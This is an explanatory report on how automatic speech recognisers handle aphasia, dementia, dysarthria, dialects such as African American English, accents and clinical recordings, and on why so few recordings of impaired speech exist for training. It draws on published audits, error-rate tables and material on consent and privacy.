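Mei and colleagues sent recordings of 321 people with aphasia and 216 control speakers to Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI. In the recordings, speakers responded to an interviewer, for example by retelling a story or describing a picture. The researchers scored the resulting transcripts against cleaned reference transcripts. They published the audit in 2026, but every transcript they scored dates from October 2023.

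All six services made more errors on aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI did best, with a WER of 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the control group. Microsoft did worst, with 17% and 9%. The averages across the six services differed widely by type of aphasia:

| Group | Speakers | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic: fluent, with trouble finding words | 98 | 11.7% |
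| Conduction: fluent, with trouble repeating what others say | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's: fluent, with poor comprehension | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's: short, effortful phrases | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global: severe loss of speech and comprehension | 12 | 30.5% |

The figure for global aphasia comes from only 12 people. The best service also depended on the type of aphasia. Whisper ranked third of the six services on anomic aphasia and last on global aphasia, so an average over all patients could lead a clinic to choose a poor service for its most severely affected patients.

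Pauses explain part of the gap in WER between speakers with aphasia and controls. Silence and other non-speech took up about 30% of the average aphasia recording and 18% of the average control recording. In the study's regression, a difference of that size adds almost three points to WER. Aphasia added another 6.6 points when the share of silence and several other features were equal, so most of the extra errors must come from something else, such as unusual word choices and broken sentences.

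The gap shrank to between one and five points when Mei and colleagues matched the groups on age, education, background noise, number of words and other features. This probably underestimates the effect of aphasia, because aphasia often makes people say less, and matching on the number of words favours those who can still speak at length. The matched sample kept 34% of the recordings of anomic aphasia, 21% of Broca's aphasia and 10% of global aphasia.

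Even the full sample leaves out some of the hardest speech. The researchers removed recordings that contained words ordinary spelling cannot represent and recordings of three words or fewer, so the test would not have included a patient who answers an agent with one distorted word.

Users were less negative than these results might suggest. In one survey, seven people with aphasia rated how well recognisers worked for them. Five chose "moderately well", one "very well" and one "not well at all". Most of the seven used recognisers often, and people who had given up on them may have been less likely to take part.

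The results are now three years old, and current services may well do better. Google alone has since released two successors to the model in the audit, and recognition of aphasic speech had already improved before 2023. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Technology‐Based Interventions in Aphasia Rehabilitation*, a systematic review, cites a WER of about 37% from an earlier system by Le and colleagues. The ranking by type of aphasia is more likely to still hold than the percentages, because it reflects how much the speech differs from ordinary speech.

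### Text that nobody said

During a long silence, the encoder's vectors contain little information about words, so a word-by-word decoder relies more on the transcript so far and on patterns from training. It can then produce a transcription hallucination as long as a sentence.

Recordings without speech give the clearest test for invented text, because the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Barański and colleagues that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. This text was often a repeated acknowledgement or a phrase typical of subtitles. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that invented text in speech with added sounds or silence became noticeably more common once a recording exceeded 30 seconds, the length that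 Whisper processes at once. Changing the decoder's settings helped only a little.

In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 segments of real interviews from AphasiaBank through Whisper twice. Of these, 5,335 came from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group. Invented text often changed between runs, so they picked out segments whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, and checked these by hand. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a large mixing bowl on one run and a sentence about dipping sticks in egg wash on the next.

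Whisper's transcripts contained invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the control segments. The true rates were probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs. The researchers judged 38% of the 312 affected transcripts to be harmful. Some of these described violence, and others gave people false names, relationships or illnesses. One added a "terror knife" and several killings to a story about a boy and an umbrella. Errors like these could end up in medical records, because some software that drafts clinical notes uses Whisper.

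Invented text was weakly linked to silence. Among speakers with aphasia, silence made up 42.4% of the segments with invented text and 40.6% of the others. In the control group, the figures were 16.2% and 15.4%. In a statistical model, more silence and more words both raised the risk of invented text, and the effect of aphasia was uncertain after accounting for them. The higher rate for aphasia may therefore reflect long pauses more than the disorder, and other people who pause a lot could face the same risk.

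Whisper improved quickly. In December 2023, after an update, it invented text for only 12 of the 187 problem segments, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Chance can explain little of this fall, because Whisper had invented text in 312 of the 374 transcripts it made of the same segments that spring. In a random sample of 250 segments, the researchers found one new case.

Koenecke and colleagues also tried the 187 segments on services from five other companies and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The test was not quite fair, since they had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed, and later evidence suggests that other recognisers also invent text. Google's Chirp 2 inserted a lot of text that the Dutch speaker with dysarthria had not said, and several open recognisers wrote numbers where Lebryk and colleagues had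 replaced them with silence.

In the October 2023 transcripts, Mei and colleagues confirmed invented text in 56 recordings, all of it from Whisper. Speakers with aphasia accounted for 53 of the 56. Their recordings were affected at about seven times the control rate, a much larger difference than Koenecke and colleagues had found. The method probably exaggerates the difference, because they checked by hand only the transcripts with the worst scores, and an invented phrase worsens the score of a short recording more. Recordings from speakers with aphasia averaged 27 words, compared with 100 for the control group. In 35 of the 56 recordings, Whisper had also switched to another language, an error that Koenecke and colleagues had left out of their count.

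In a further experiment in February 2024, Mei and colleagues altered 241 recordings in several ways and ran them through Whisper. Adding ten seconds of silence at the start did not significantly increase the number of inventions, but adding loud noise throughout or cutting the recording off mid-sentence did. After a cut, Whisper tended to add one or two words that could plausibly have come next. An endpointer that interrupts a speaker might therefore cause a transcription error as well. The recogniser would complete the sentence with a guess, and the language model would get no sign that the speaker had more to say.

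### Dementia and mild cognitive impairment

Cohn and colleagues analysed recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa during a video call. Twenty-five had dementia, 28 had mild cognitive impairment and 30 had normal cognition. Everyone read the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary or grammar cannot explain the results. The researchers used the small and medium versions of Whisper, which can run on a laptop and so keep patients' recordings private.

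WER averaged about 32% for people with dementia, 14% for those with mild impairment and 12% for those with normal cognition. The difference between the last two groups was well within chance. For people with dementia, recognition was worst on smart-home commands such as "Alexa, play jazz", while their reminders were transcribed about as accurately as other people's. A likely reason is that many of the smart-home commands are very short and give the decoder little context.

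People with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly, and their voices showed more shimmer, a slight irregularity in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. Quiet speech and shimmer were both associated with more errors. The errors did not come from long pauses, since the dementia group's recordings contained a smaller share of silence than the others, possibly because these speakers did not pause after "Alexa" as the task required. The speakers were also reading aloud, so they did not have to search for words, a common cause of pauses in conversation.

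The 32% figure could be too high or too low for a health agent. The medium model reduced errors much more for the dementia group than for the others, so a larger or newer recogniser might narrow the gap further. But the figure could be too low because free conversation is harder to recognise than reading, and because Cohn and colleagues excluded people with severe impairment and recordings in which the speaker departed from the script. They also excluded two participants with dementia who had difficulty saying the wake word, which would have made the assistant almost unusable for them in daily life.

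German recordings show a similar pattern with a larger model. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) compared Whisper large-v3 with two other open recognisers on healthy speakers, people with mild impairment and people with dementia. Whisper made the fewest errors in every task. The paper says impaired speech is harder to recognise because of pauses, irregular articulation and speech disorders, which become more common as cognition declines.

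A transcript with a low error rate can still systematically omit certain kinds of words. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026), Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 8.6% on the spontaneous speech of older adults. Across three sizes of Whisper, deletions made up nearly half of the errors, and hesitations and other disfluencies were the most likely to be deleted. An agent that sets reminders doesn't need them, but a clinician or program screening for early signs of cognitive decline would lose some of the evidence.

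## Why are speakers of some dialects misrecognised?

Dialect speakers without an impairment talk fluently, and people from their community understand them. But recognisers make more errors on some dialects because they were trained mostly on recordings and text in another variety. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), five commercial services made nearly twice as many errors on Black American speakers as on white ones. Error rates have since fallen for most groups, but large relative differences remain.

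### How a dialect feature becomes an error

Many English speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" becomes "tes'" and "cold" becomes "col'". This is frequent in African American English, especially before another consonant. Without the burst of sound that marks the "t" in "test", the shorter word is easier for a recogniser to confuse with others. Mojarad and Tang (2025) report in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* that "tes'" is one sound away from 21 English words, including "guess" and "ten".

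The surrounding words can help a recogniser rule out these near neighbours. Mojarad and Tang used wav2vec 2.0, an open recogniser from Meta that works from sound without a separate language model. When they added a language model, errors in which a near neighbour replaced the intended word fell from 1,006 to 277. However, the language model was trained on transcripts of the same interviews, so its training data already included the dialect and much of what the speakers would say.

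An ordinary language model predicts dialect speech less well, so using context can introduce errors. African American English allows speakers to leave out "is" and "are" where standard English allows a contraction, as in "he a pastor". Koenecke and colleagues tested how well GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, predicted such phrases. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model treats as reasonable continuations at each point, so lower is better. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". A decoder that makes similar predictions will tend to write "he's", which counts as an error but preserves the meaning.

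Speech recognisers may lose the meaning of habitual "be". *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) gives the example "I be in my office by 7:30", which means that the speaker is usually there by then. "I'll be" differs from "I be" only by an "l" that is often short and weak, so the encoder's vectors for the two can be very similar. The decoder then relies on what usually follows "I". Because "I'll be" is common in standard text and "I be" is rare, it may write "I'll be in my office by 7:30", which turns a habit into a plan. The same error would turn a patient's report of a recurring symptom, "I be dizzy in the morning", into a prediction, "I'll be dizzy in the morning", but WER would count it as one wrong word out of six.

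Martin and Tang tested 376 instances of habitual "be" and 2,974 other instances of "be" from interviews with African American speakers. They gave the recognisers either a short stretch of speech between two pauses or the speaker's whole turn. These are the shares of "be" that each recogniser got right:

| Recogniser | Audio supplied | Habitual "be" | Other "be" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Speech | Short stretch | 33% | 72% |
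| Google Cloud Speech | Whole turn | 29% | 77% |
| Mozilla DeepSpeech | Short stretch | 8% | 39% |
| Mozilla DeepSpeech | Whole turn | 15% | 49% |

More context helped Google's recogniser with standard uses of "be" but slightly worsened its recognition of the dialect use, habitual "be". Habitual "be" was still harder to recognise after Martin and Tang controlled for background noise, speaking speed and the amount of context. Both recognisers are now old, but the suggested cause, a decoder biased towards standard grammar, could affect any system trained mostly on standard text.

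Dialects also differ in rhythm, including which syllables speakers stress, how long they hold vowels and how their pitch moves. A recogniser trained on speech with short, blurred vowels in unstressed syllables may mistake a full vowel for part of another word. Koenecke and colleagues list rhythm, pitch and vowel length among the likely causes of the gap they found, but did not measure the effect of each.

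### The 2020 test of five services

Koenecke and colleagues used recordings from two collections of interviews, one with Black speakers in the eastern United States and one with white speakers in California. They matched 2,141 clips from 73 Black speakers with 2,141 clips from 42 white speakers by age, gender and clip length, for a total of 19.8 hours of audio. They sent the clips to speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

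WER averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest error rates (27% and 15%) and Apple the highest (45% and 23%). The average WER across the services was above 50%, too high for a transcript to be useful, for 23% of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips from white speakers. Black men had the highest error rate (41%), followed by Black women (30%), white men (21%) and white women (17%).

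Error rates also differed between places. A linguist counted dialect features in 50 clips from each of the three eastern sites, and the order matched the order of the error rates:

| Site | Speakers | Dialect features per 100 words | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 8.8 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 4.7 | 20% |
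| Sacramento, California | 17 white | Not counted | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | Not counted | 15% |

Black speakers in Rochester, who used few dialect features, had error rates close to those of the white speakers. This suggests that dialect explains much of the racial gap, although the Princeville interviews were also older and recorded on cassette tape, which may have added errors.

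The researchers then asked whether vocabulary, grammar or sound was responsible for the gap. Vocabulary could not explain it, since 98 to 99% of the words each group used appeared somewhere in the services' output. The Black speakers' words were easier overall for three public language models to predict, despite grammar such as "he a pastor", probably because these speakers used fewer different words. The researchers also compared 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Averaged over the five services, WER was about 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. Because the words were identical, the difference had to come from how the speakers sounded.

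Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the main cause was sound rather than grammar. The role of sound is well supported, but the phrase test could hardly have detected an effect of grammar, because it included only phrases that a white speaker had also said, which excluded most dialect grammar. Grammatical features were also rare, averaging 0.5 per hand-coded clip, compared with 3.5 for pronunciation features. They could therefore cause serious errors in the sentences that contain them but have little effect on the average error rate.

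The 2020 study also compared speakers from opposite sides of the country. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, removed that difference by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. They tested four services in 2022 on words read aloud in a fixed sentence, so grammar could not vary. WER averaged 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers. In one typical error, "pen" was transcribed as "pin", because some speakers pronounce the two vowels alike before "n". Each group had only four speakers, and IBM's service made as many errors on white speakers as on African American ones. Still, the results support the view that pronunciation alone can cause a gap.

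### Grammar does more damage where it occurs

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, November 2026) separates the two causes much better. It uses 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 African American speakers, and compares dropped final consonants with fully pronounced ones, and missing "is" or "are" with cases where the speaker said the verb.

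A dropped consonant mainly affected recognition of the word it belonged to. The odds of transcribing that word exactly were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the full consonant cluster. Dropping a consonant raised the word error rate (WER) of the whole stretch of speech by about three percentage points at most, whereas leaving out "is" or "are" raised it by 10 to 14 points in all five recognisers.

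Some of these extra errors are probably harmless. One speaker said "They almost alike", and a recogniser that wrote "they're almost alike" would score 33% WER without changing the meaning. However, when the verb was missing, recognisers were also less likely to get other words in the same stretch right, so the errors apparently went beyond an added "is". Mojarad and Tang did not check what the recognisers wrote where the verb was missing, so the number of harmful errors is unknown.

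The effect of dropped consonants may be larger than it looks. The software that judged whether a speaker had dropped the consonant agreed with one human annotator on only 64% of the words and with another on 41%. The annotators agreed with each other on 60%. Misclassified words usually make a real difference look smaller.

Neither a larger model nor more training data solved the problem. The larger version of wav2vec 2.0 had a lower WER than the smaller one, but the missing verb reduced its accuracy slightly more. The same was true of a recogniser trained on ten times as much speech as its counterpart. The five systems had WERs between 28.5% and 56.4% and included only the smallest version of Whisper, so the strongest current recognisers could behave differently.

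### Has the gap narrowed?

Whether the gap between two groups has narrowed depends on whether we subtract their error rates or divide them. If the word error rate falls from 40% to 10% for one group and from 20% to 5% for another, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to five, but the first group's error rate is still twice as high.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared three generations of open recognisers on phone recordings from speakers of several ethnic groups. The best recogniser of the newest generation, which uses large language models as decoders, had a WER of 4.73%. Whisper and others of its generation had WERs of 7.8 to 11.5%, and wav2vec 2.0 had 32%. With an overall WER as low as 4.73%, the gap between groups in percentage points is very probably smaller than in the 2020 test.

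The relative gap remained large. The highest group error rate was 2.28 times the lowest for IBM's Granite, which had the smallest relative gap of the accurate models, and 3.13 to 4.04 times the lowest for versions of Whisper. We can't conclude from these ratios that the gap has grown since 2020, because the highest and lowest of several groups will usually be further apart than two group averages. But the ratios are evidence against the worry that a language model's predictions would make racial gaps worse, since Granite has a language model as its decoder and had a smaller relative gap than Whisper. A model can also have a low ratio and still be inaccurate. Wav2vec 2.0 had the lowest ratio, 1.58, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%.

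Progress is less reliable for regional and second-language accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the most errors on average. The average gap over the period ranged from 9 to 26 points across the sets. It shrank significantly in only two sets. In one of those, which compared Irish with southern British English, the newest system's gap was back at the average of about nine points.

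Newer systems sometimes recognised some speakers much less accurately than older ones. On one set of simple sentences, WER for English with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with MMS, a later system from Meta, than with a version of Whisper. MMS was built to cover many more languages, and a clinic would hardly choose it for English, so this is partly a comparison of products with different purposes. Still, it shows that a newer model is not automatically a safe replacement. Metzger and colleagues also counted the English tests that developers had reported for these systems, and only 12 of 61 took any account of accent. Developers who do not test an accent will not notice when an update makes recognition worse for people who speak with it.

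*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) summarises research by Graham and Roll, who found that Whisper was more accurate on North American accents than on British or Australian ones, and more accurate on native than on non-native speech. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2025 follow-up in which the relative gap for second-language speakers widened as recognisers became larger and more accurate.

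Developers can make faster progress when they target accents. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to improve recognition across more than 200 languages, accents and dialects. On the accented and dialect recordings, the best entry's character error rate (the same measure, counted in letters) was 30.2% lower than the best baseline's.

None of these studies repeated the 2020 test with today's commercial services, so the size of the current gap for African American English in natural conversation is uncertain.

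### Recordings from clinics

Clinical conversations are harder to recognise than phone commands. *Decoding disparities*, a 2024 study by Zolnoori and colleagues, tested recognisers on home-care patients talking with nurses. For Amazon's general service, the median WER was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review. Amazon's WER was 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, compared with 37% on those of more than eleven. Much of this error came from assigning words to the wrong speaker, which is a serious fault when patients give one-word answers such as "no".

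India offers a test with several languages in the same setting. In December 2025, Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, evaluated eight recognisers on 162 real interviews from a psychiatric and neurological teaching hospital. The interviews involved 110 patients and seven clinicians, who spoke Indian English, Hindi or Kannada, a language of southern India. Staff recorded them on Android phones, often in busy wards. Six of the recognisers covered all three languages:

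| Recogniser | Indian English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 19% | 35% |
| Sarvam Saarika 2.5 | 34% | 39% | 54% |
| Gemma 3n | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 47% | 72% | 99% |
| Omnilingual | 59% | 44% | 77% |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 75% | 86% | 95% |

Gemini, a general model, did far better than Google's dedicated recogniser and Sarvam's, which was designed for Indian languages. In Kannada, Whisper and Google Speech-to-Text mostly erred by leaving words out, so their transcripts were closer to blank than garbled. A setting may have contributed, as it did for Microsoft's service in the aphasia audit.

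Every recogniser performed worst on Kannada. Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to scarce training data and partly to the language itself. Kannada words often carry several endings, and one wrong ending makes the whole word count as an error, so a Kannada transcript with a 35% word error rate may preserve more meaning than an English one with the same rate. The English figure reflects ward noise, psychiatric symptoms that speed up or slow down speech, and switching between languages, as well as accent.

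The researchers broke down the results by speaker for Sarvam only, because it was the most accurate recogniser that also gave the time of each word:

| Group | Indian English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 47% | 56% | 72% |
| Clinicians | 44% | 45% | 63% |
| Men | 47% | 47% | 60% |
| Women | 44% | 56% | 50% |

Patients had higher error rates than clinicians in every language. They tend to give short or broken-off answers, use more local vocabulary and speak further from the microphone, while clinicians repeat familiar questions. An overall word error rate for a consultation therefore understates the error rate for the patient's speech, which usually matters more for diagnosis.

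Gender had no consistent effect. Women's speech was misrecognised more often than men's in Hindi, but less often in the other two languages. The figures split by both gender and role are unreliable. The medians for male and female patients are both above the median for all patients, which is impossible if they describe the same recordings, and the results for clinicians are based on only seven people.

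Patients without a university degree had a WER of 43%, compared with 38% for graduates. Part of this difference is due to language, because graduates were more common in the English interviews, which were easier to recognise. Within the English interviews, graduates had a slightly higher WER than non-graduates. The evidence for a regional difference is even weaker, because the 61% WER for English speakers from western India, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to abbreviations, comes from a single recording.

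### Dialect and impairment

Training collections contain few recordings of dialect speakers or people with speech impairments. The two groups need different remedies because speakers of a dialect share pronunciations. If a recogniser learns from one speaker that "tes'" can mean "test", it can apply the rule to millions of others. The distortions in dysarthria are more individual and less consistent, and training on other people's voices still left many errors for speakers with cerebral palsy. Dialect speech is also easier to transcribe, since any careful listener from the community can do it, whereas strangers often cannot understand severe dysarthria.

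Even so, speakers of the same dialect differ. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research, describes variation by region, generation and gender, so recordings of older men in one city will improve recognition less for a young woman elsewhere than for other older men in that city. Equal amounts of data from each dialect may not be enough either. Mojarad and Tang cite work on Irish in which a recogniser trained on a balanced mix of dialects still performed unequally across them.

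When someone has both a dialect and a speech impairment, the combined effect on recognition could be larger than the sum of the separate effects. For example, some speakers pronounce a final "d" more like a "t", which leaves vowel length as the main cue that separates "bead" from "beat". If dysarthria also removes that cue, the two words become harder to tell apart. Mojarad and Tang found that the effects of dropped consonants and missing verbs added up, but both are dialect features, so the result is little evidence of what happens when a dialect is combined with slurred speech.

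There is little direct evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 German study by Just and colleagues of people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, in which recognition was worse for those born outside Germany. This suggests that an accent increases errors within a clinical group. Because all the participants had a diagnosis, the study cannot show whether the effects of accent and disorder add or multiply.

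Dialect can also be mistaken for a symptom. People with Broca's aphasia often leave out small words such as "is", so "he a pastor" could be a sign of aphasia in one patient and ordinary dialect grammar in another. A recogniser that inserts "is" hides the first patient's symptom, but if it transcribes the second patient accurately, a program that expects standard grammar could wrongly detect a disorder. A clinician needs to know how the patient spoke before the stroke to tell the difference.

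## Why are there so few recordings to train on?

The largest shared collection of speech affected by disability contains 1,090 hours from about 1,130 people. OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3 on roughly 4,600 times as much. Recordings are scarce because suitable speakers are hard to find, recording tires them, few people can transcribe the hardest speech, and privacy rules and licences limit what researchers may share. Scarcity explains much, but not all, of the recognition gap.

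### The main collections

The speaker and hour counts below leave out comparison speakers without a condition.

| Collection | Speakers | Amount of speech | Conditions | Languages | Kind of speech | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 8 | 7.3 hours | Cerebral palsy, ALS | English | Read words and sentences | Non-commercial users |
| UASpeech | 16 | About 9 hours | Cerebral palsy | English | Read single words | Academic and government laboratories |
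| AphasiaBank | Several hundred | 5,335 clips in one 2024 study | Aphasia | Mostly English | Interviews, storytelling | Non-commercial users |
| FluencyBank | No fixed total | 3,430 clips in one 2026 study | Stuttering | Mostly English | Interviews, some reading | Non-commercial users |
| Project Euphonia | About 3,000 | Over 1,400 hours by 2021 | ALS, Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy and others | English, later also Spanish, French, Japanese and Hindi | Mostly read phrases | Google |
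| Speech Accessibility Project | About 1,130 | 1,090 hours | Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, stroke | English | Read and spontaneous | Approved universities, companies and nonprofits |

Published dataset sizes can overstate how much dysarthric speech is available. *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) gives 103 hours for UASpeech, but this figure apparently counts the same speech seven times, once for each microphone that recorded it. In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) measured the recordings from one microphone and found an average of 1,887 seconds per speaker, of which only 564 were speech. That makes about 15 hours of recordings for 28 speakers, including the comparison group. *Interpretable Deep Learning Model for the Detection and Reconstruction of Dysarthric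 Speech* (2019) attributes 9.4 of those hours to speakers with dysarthria. TORGO's total falls from about 21 hours to 7.3 without its comparison group, according to *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025).

AphasiaBank and FluencyBank belong to TalkBank, an archive that grows as research groups contribute recordings. Project Euphonia, Google's own collection, had over 1,400 hours of speech from 1,330 people in August 2021, according to Google Research's *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset*. The number of recordings has since grown by about half, so the collection probably now exceeds 2,000 hours.

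*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) puts Whisper large-v3's training data at about 5 million hours. That is about 4,600 times as much as the Speech Accessibility Project's current release, and nearly 700,000 times as much as the dysarthric speech in TORGO. Even the original Whisper's 680,000 hours are about 620 times the project's total.

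These ratios exaggerate the disadvantage because developers rarely train a recogniser on these collections alone. They usually fine-tune one already trained on ordinary speech, which takes far less data. In Speech Technology's *The Speech Accessibility Project Could Open Doors*, Mark Hasegawa-Johnson, who leads the project, said 1,000 transcribed hours would be enough for a working recogniser. The project has now passed that total, but the total doesn't show whether there is enough data for conditions or severity levels that make up only a small part of it.

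### Finding the speakers

Speech varies so much between and within conditions that a useful collection needs many speakers of each kind. *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* needed 25 datasets in 12 languages to reach 3,374 speakers, and many of them had no impairment. Among the speakers with an impairment of known severity, 371 had a mild impairment, 182 a moderate one and only 78 a severe one.

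People with severe impairments are often the hardest to recruit. They may need help to operate the equipment, and some cannot manage long sessions. The first release of the Speech Accessibility Project contained recordings only of people with Parkinson's disease. *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that speech therapists rated the intelligibility of 76% of the assessed recordings as within normal limits, and only 1.5% as severely impaired. The data for the project's 2025 recognition challenge covered five conditions, but *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) found that most of the recordings were still at the mildest level of intelligibility loss.

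People with Parkinson's disease also produced 73.4% of the training speech in that challenge (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*). The organisers changed the mix for the second challenge, in 2026. Only 13 of the 193 speakers in its hidden tests have Parkinson's disease, while 66 have ALS and 58 have cerebral palsy (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026, *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*).

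Most speakers in these collections are adults. Children are harder to record because they lose interest, interrupt themselves, lean away from the microphone or put their hands over their mouths, according to *Challenges and practical guidelines for atypical speech data collection* (Yue, Barberis and colleagues, 2025), which draws on seven projects. *My Voice Library*, a planned repository of audio and video from children with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, should fill part of this gap.

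Most languages have no large collection of atypical speech. *Market shaping via digital public infrastructure for assistive technology* points out that many languages of poorer countries also lack more basic resources, such as pronunciation dictionaries and recordings aligned with text. For these languages, developers may have to build an ordinary recogniser before they can adapt it to impaired speech.

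### Recording and transcribing

Project Euphonia originally asked each person to record 1,500 phrases. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (Jiang, Tobin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google cut this to 300 after finding that about 20 minutes of speech could be enough to personalise a recogniser for some uses. The team also removed phrases that were too hard to pronounce or focused too much on physical mobility.

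Spontaneous speech is also hard to record cleanly. Therapists often have to encourage people with aphasia to speak, and the two voices then overlap. Tremor or poor posture can change a speaker's distance from the microphone, and hospital machines add noise. Yue and colleagues nevertheless advise against making recordings too clean, because a recogniser should be trained on speech recorded in conditions like those in which people will use it.

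Software that removes faulty recordings can also remove valid ones. Google's team tested a voice activity detector on 825,000 recordings, and it marked about 8,000 as containing no speech. Speech therapists listened to 596 of these and found speech in 47.7%. In a simulation with 20 of the most affected speakers, this detector would have discarded about 4,000 of 32,000 recordings, while another would have discarded only about 500. The difference was 175 recordings per person, or at least an hour of effort each. Google decided not to use such detectors to clean the collection.

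A transcriber then has to work out what the person said. When someone reads a known sentence, that sentence serves as a first transcript, and a person only needs to check for misreadings. Jiang and colleagues checked recordings of nine speakers with Down syndrome and found that, on average, fewer than 5% contained words that differed from the sentence the speaker was given. Correcting the transcripts had no clear effect on training, but it usually lowered the measured error rate, because the recogniser had correctly transcribed some of the misread words.

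Spontaneous speech has no script to check a transcript against. In a Dutch project with one speaker with dysarthria, transcribers listened several times and still disagreed about faint sounds at the ends of words. They then asked the speaker to explain the passages they could not understand. Few participants could or would spend so much time helping transcribers, and someone with aphasia might not be able to say which word they had meant.

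Starting from a recogniser's draft made transcription about four times faster in work on aphasia that Yue and colleagues cite. The saving is probably smaller for severely impaired speech, where the draft contains more errors. A tired transcriber might also accept a draft that is fluent but wrong, which would put the recogniser's mistakes into the training data.

### Consent, privacy and licences

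Yue and colleagues surveyed fifteen researchers from the seven projects. Ethical and legal problems came up in all seven projects, and recruitment and transcription problems each came up in six. A voice can identify a person, and impaired speech can also reveal a health condition. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, therefore restricts how researchers collect and share such recordings. Software can disguise a voice, but it might also alter the slurring or breathiness that makes the recording useful.

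Privacy laws can restrict whose speech researchers can collect. The Speech Accessibility Project, run by the University of Illinois, cannot currently recruit people in Illinois, Texas or Washington because of those states' privacy laws.

Collections can also shrink. The University of Illinois, which distributes UASpeech, says the collection began with 19 speakers with cerebral palsy and now has 16, because people withdrew permission or their data became corrupted. The original consent forms allow only academic and government laboratories to use the recordings, so a later change of policy would not be enough to give companies access.

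Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues explain that UASpeech and TalkBank forbade commercial use in the belief that most privacy violations would be commercial. The ban also stops companies from using the recordings to improve their products, which is how most patients would benefit. Google holds Project Euphonia's recordings, but the original consent did not allow it to distribute them. It now lets participants choose to share theirs with the Speech Accessibility Project.

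Even a shared collection may lack information that researchers need. The Speech Accessibility Project releases age, gender, race, ethnicity and region only as totals, not for each participant, according to its *FAQ on using our data*. This helps keep participants from being identified, but it also means outside researchers can't test whether a dialect and a speech impairment together cause more errors than either alone.

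### Psychiatric conversations

Psychiatric conversations are especially hard to share because the words are as sensitive as the voice. Someone who reads "Set an alarm" reveals little beyond how they speak, but a patient in therapy may describe abuse, drug use or suicidal thoughts, and may name relatives who never agreed to appear in a recording.

Deleting names from the transcript leaves them in the audio, and an unusual sequence of events can identify a patient even without names. A reviewer would have to listen to every session and silence the identifying passages. Google's team reviews spontaneous recordings for personal information before adding them to Euphonia. Identifying passages may make up much of a therapy conversation, so removing them could leave little connected speech.

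Valid consent is also harder to obtain. A patient in crisis may be unable to weigh the risks, and may find it awkward to refuse a request from the clinic that treats them. Actors reading scripts would avoid these problems, but their speech might lack the long silences, crying and medication effects that a recogniser needs to learn.

Developers can test recognisers on private recordings without receiving them. In the Speech Accessibility Project's 2025 challenge, teams submitted their models to a private server that held the test recordings, and received only scores. A psychiatric hospital could host its own recordings in the same way. Training on them would be harder, because the hospital would need far more computing power and the trained model might later reproduce private details.

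### How the Speech Accessibility Project works

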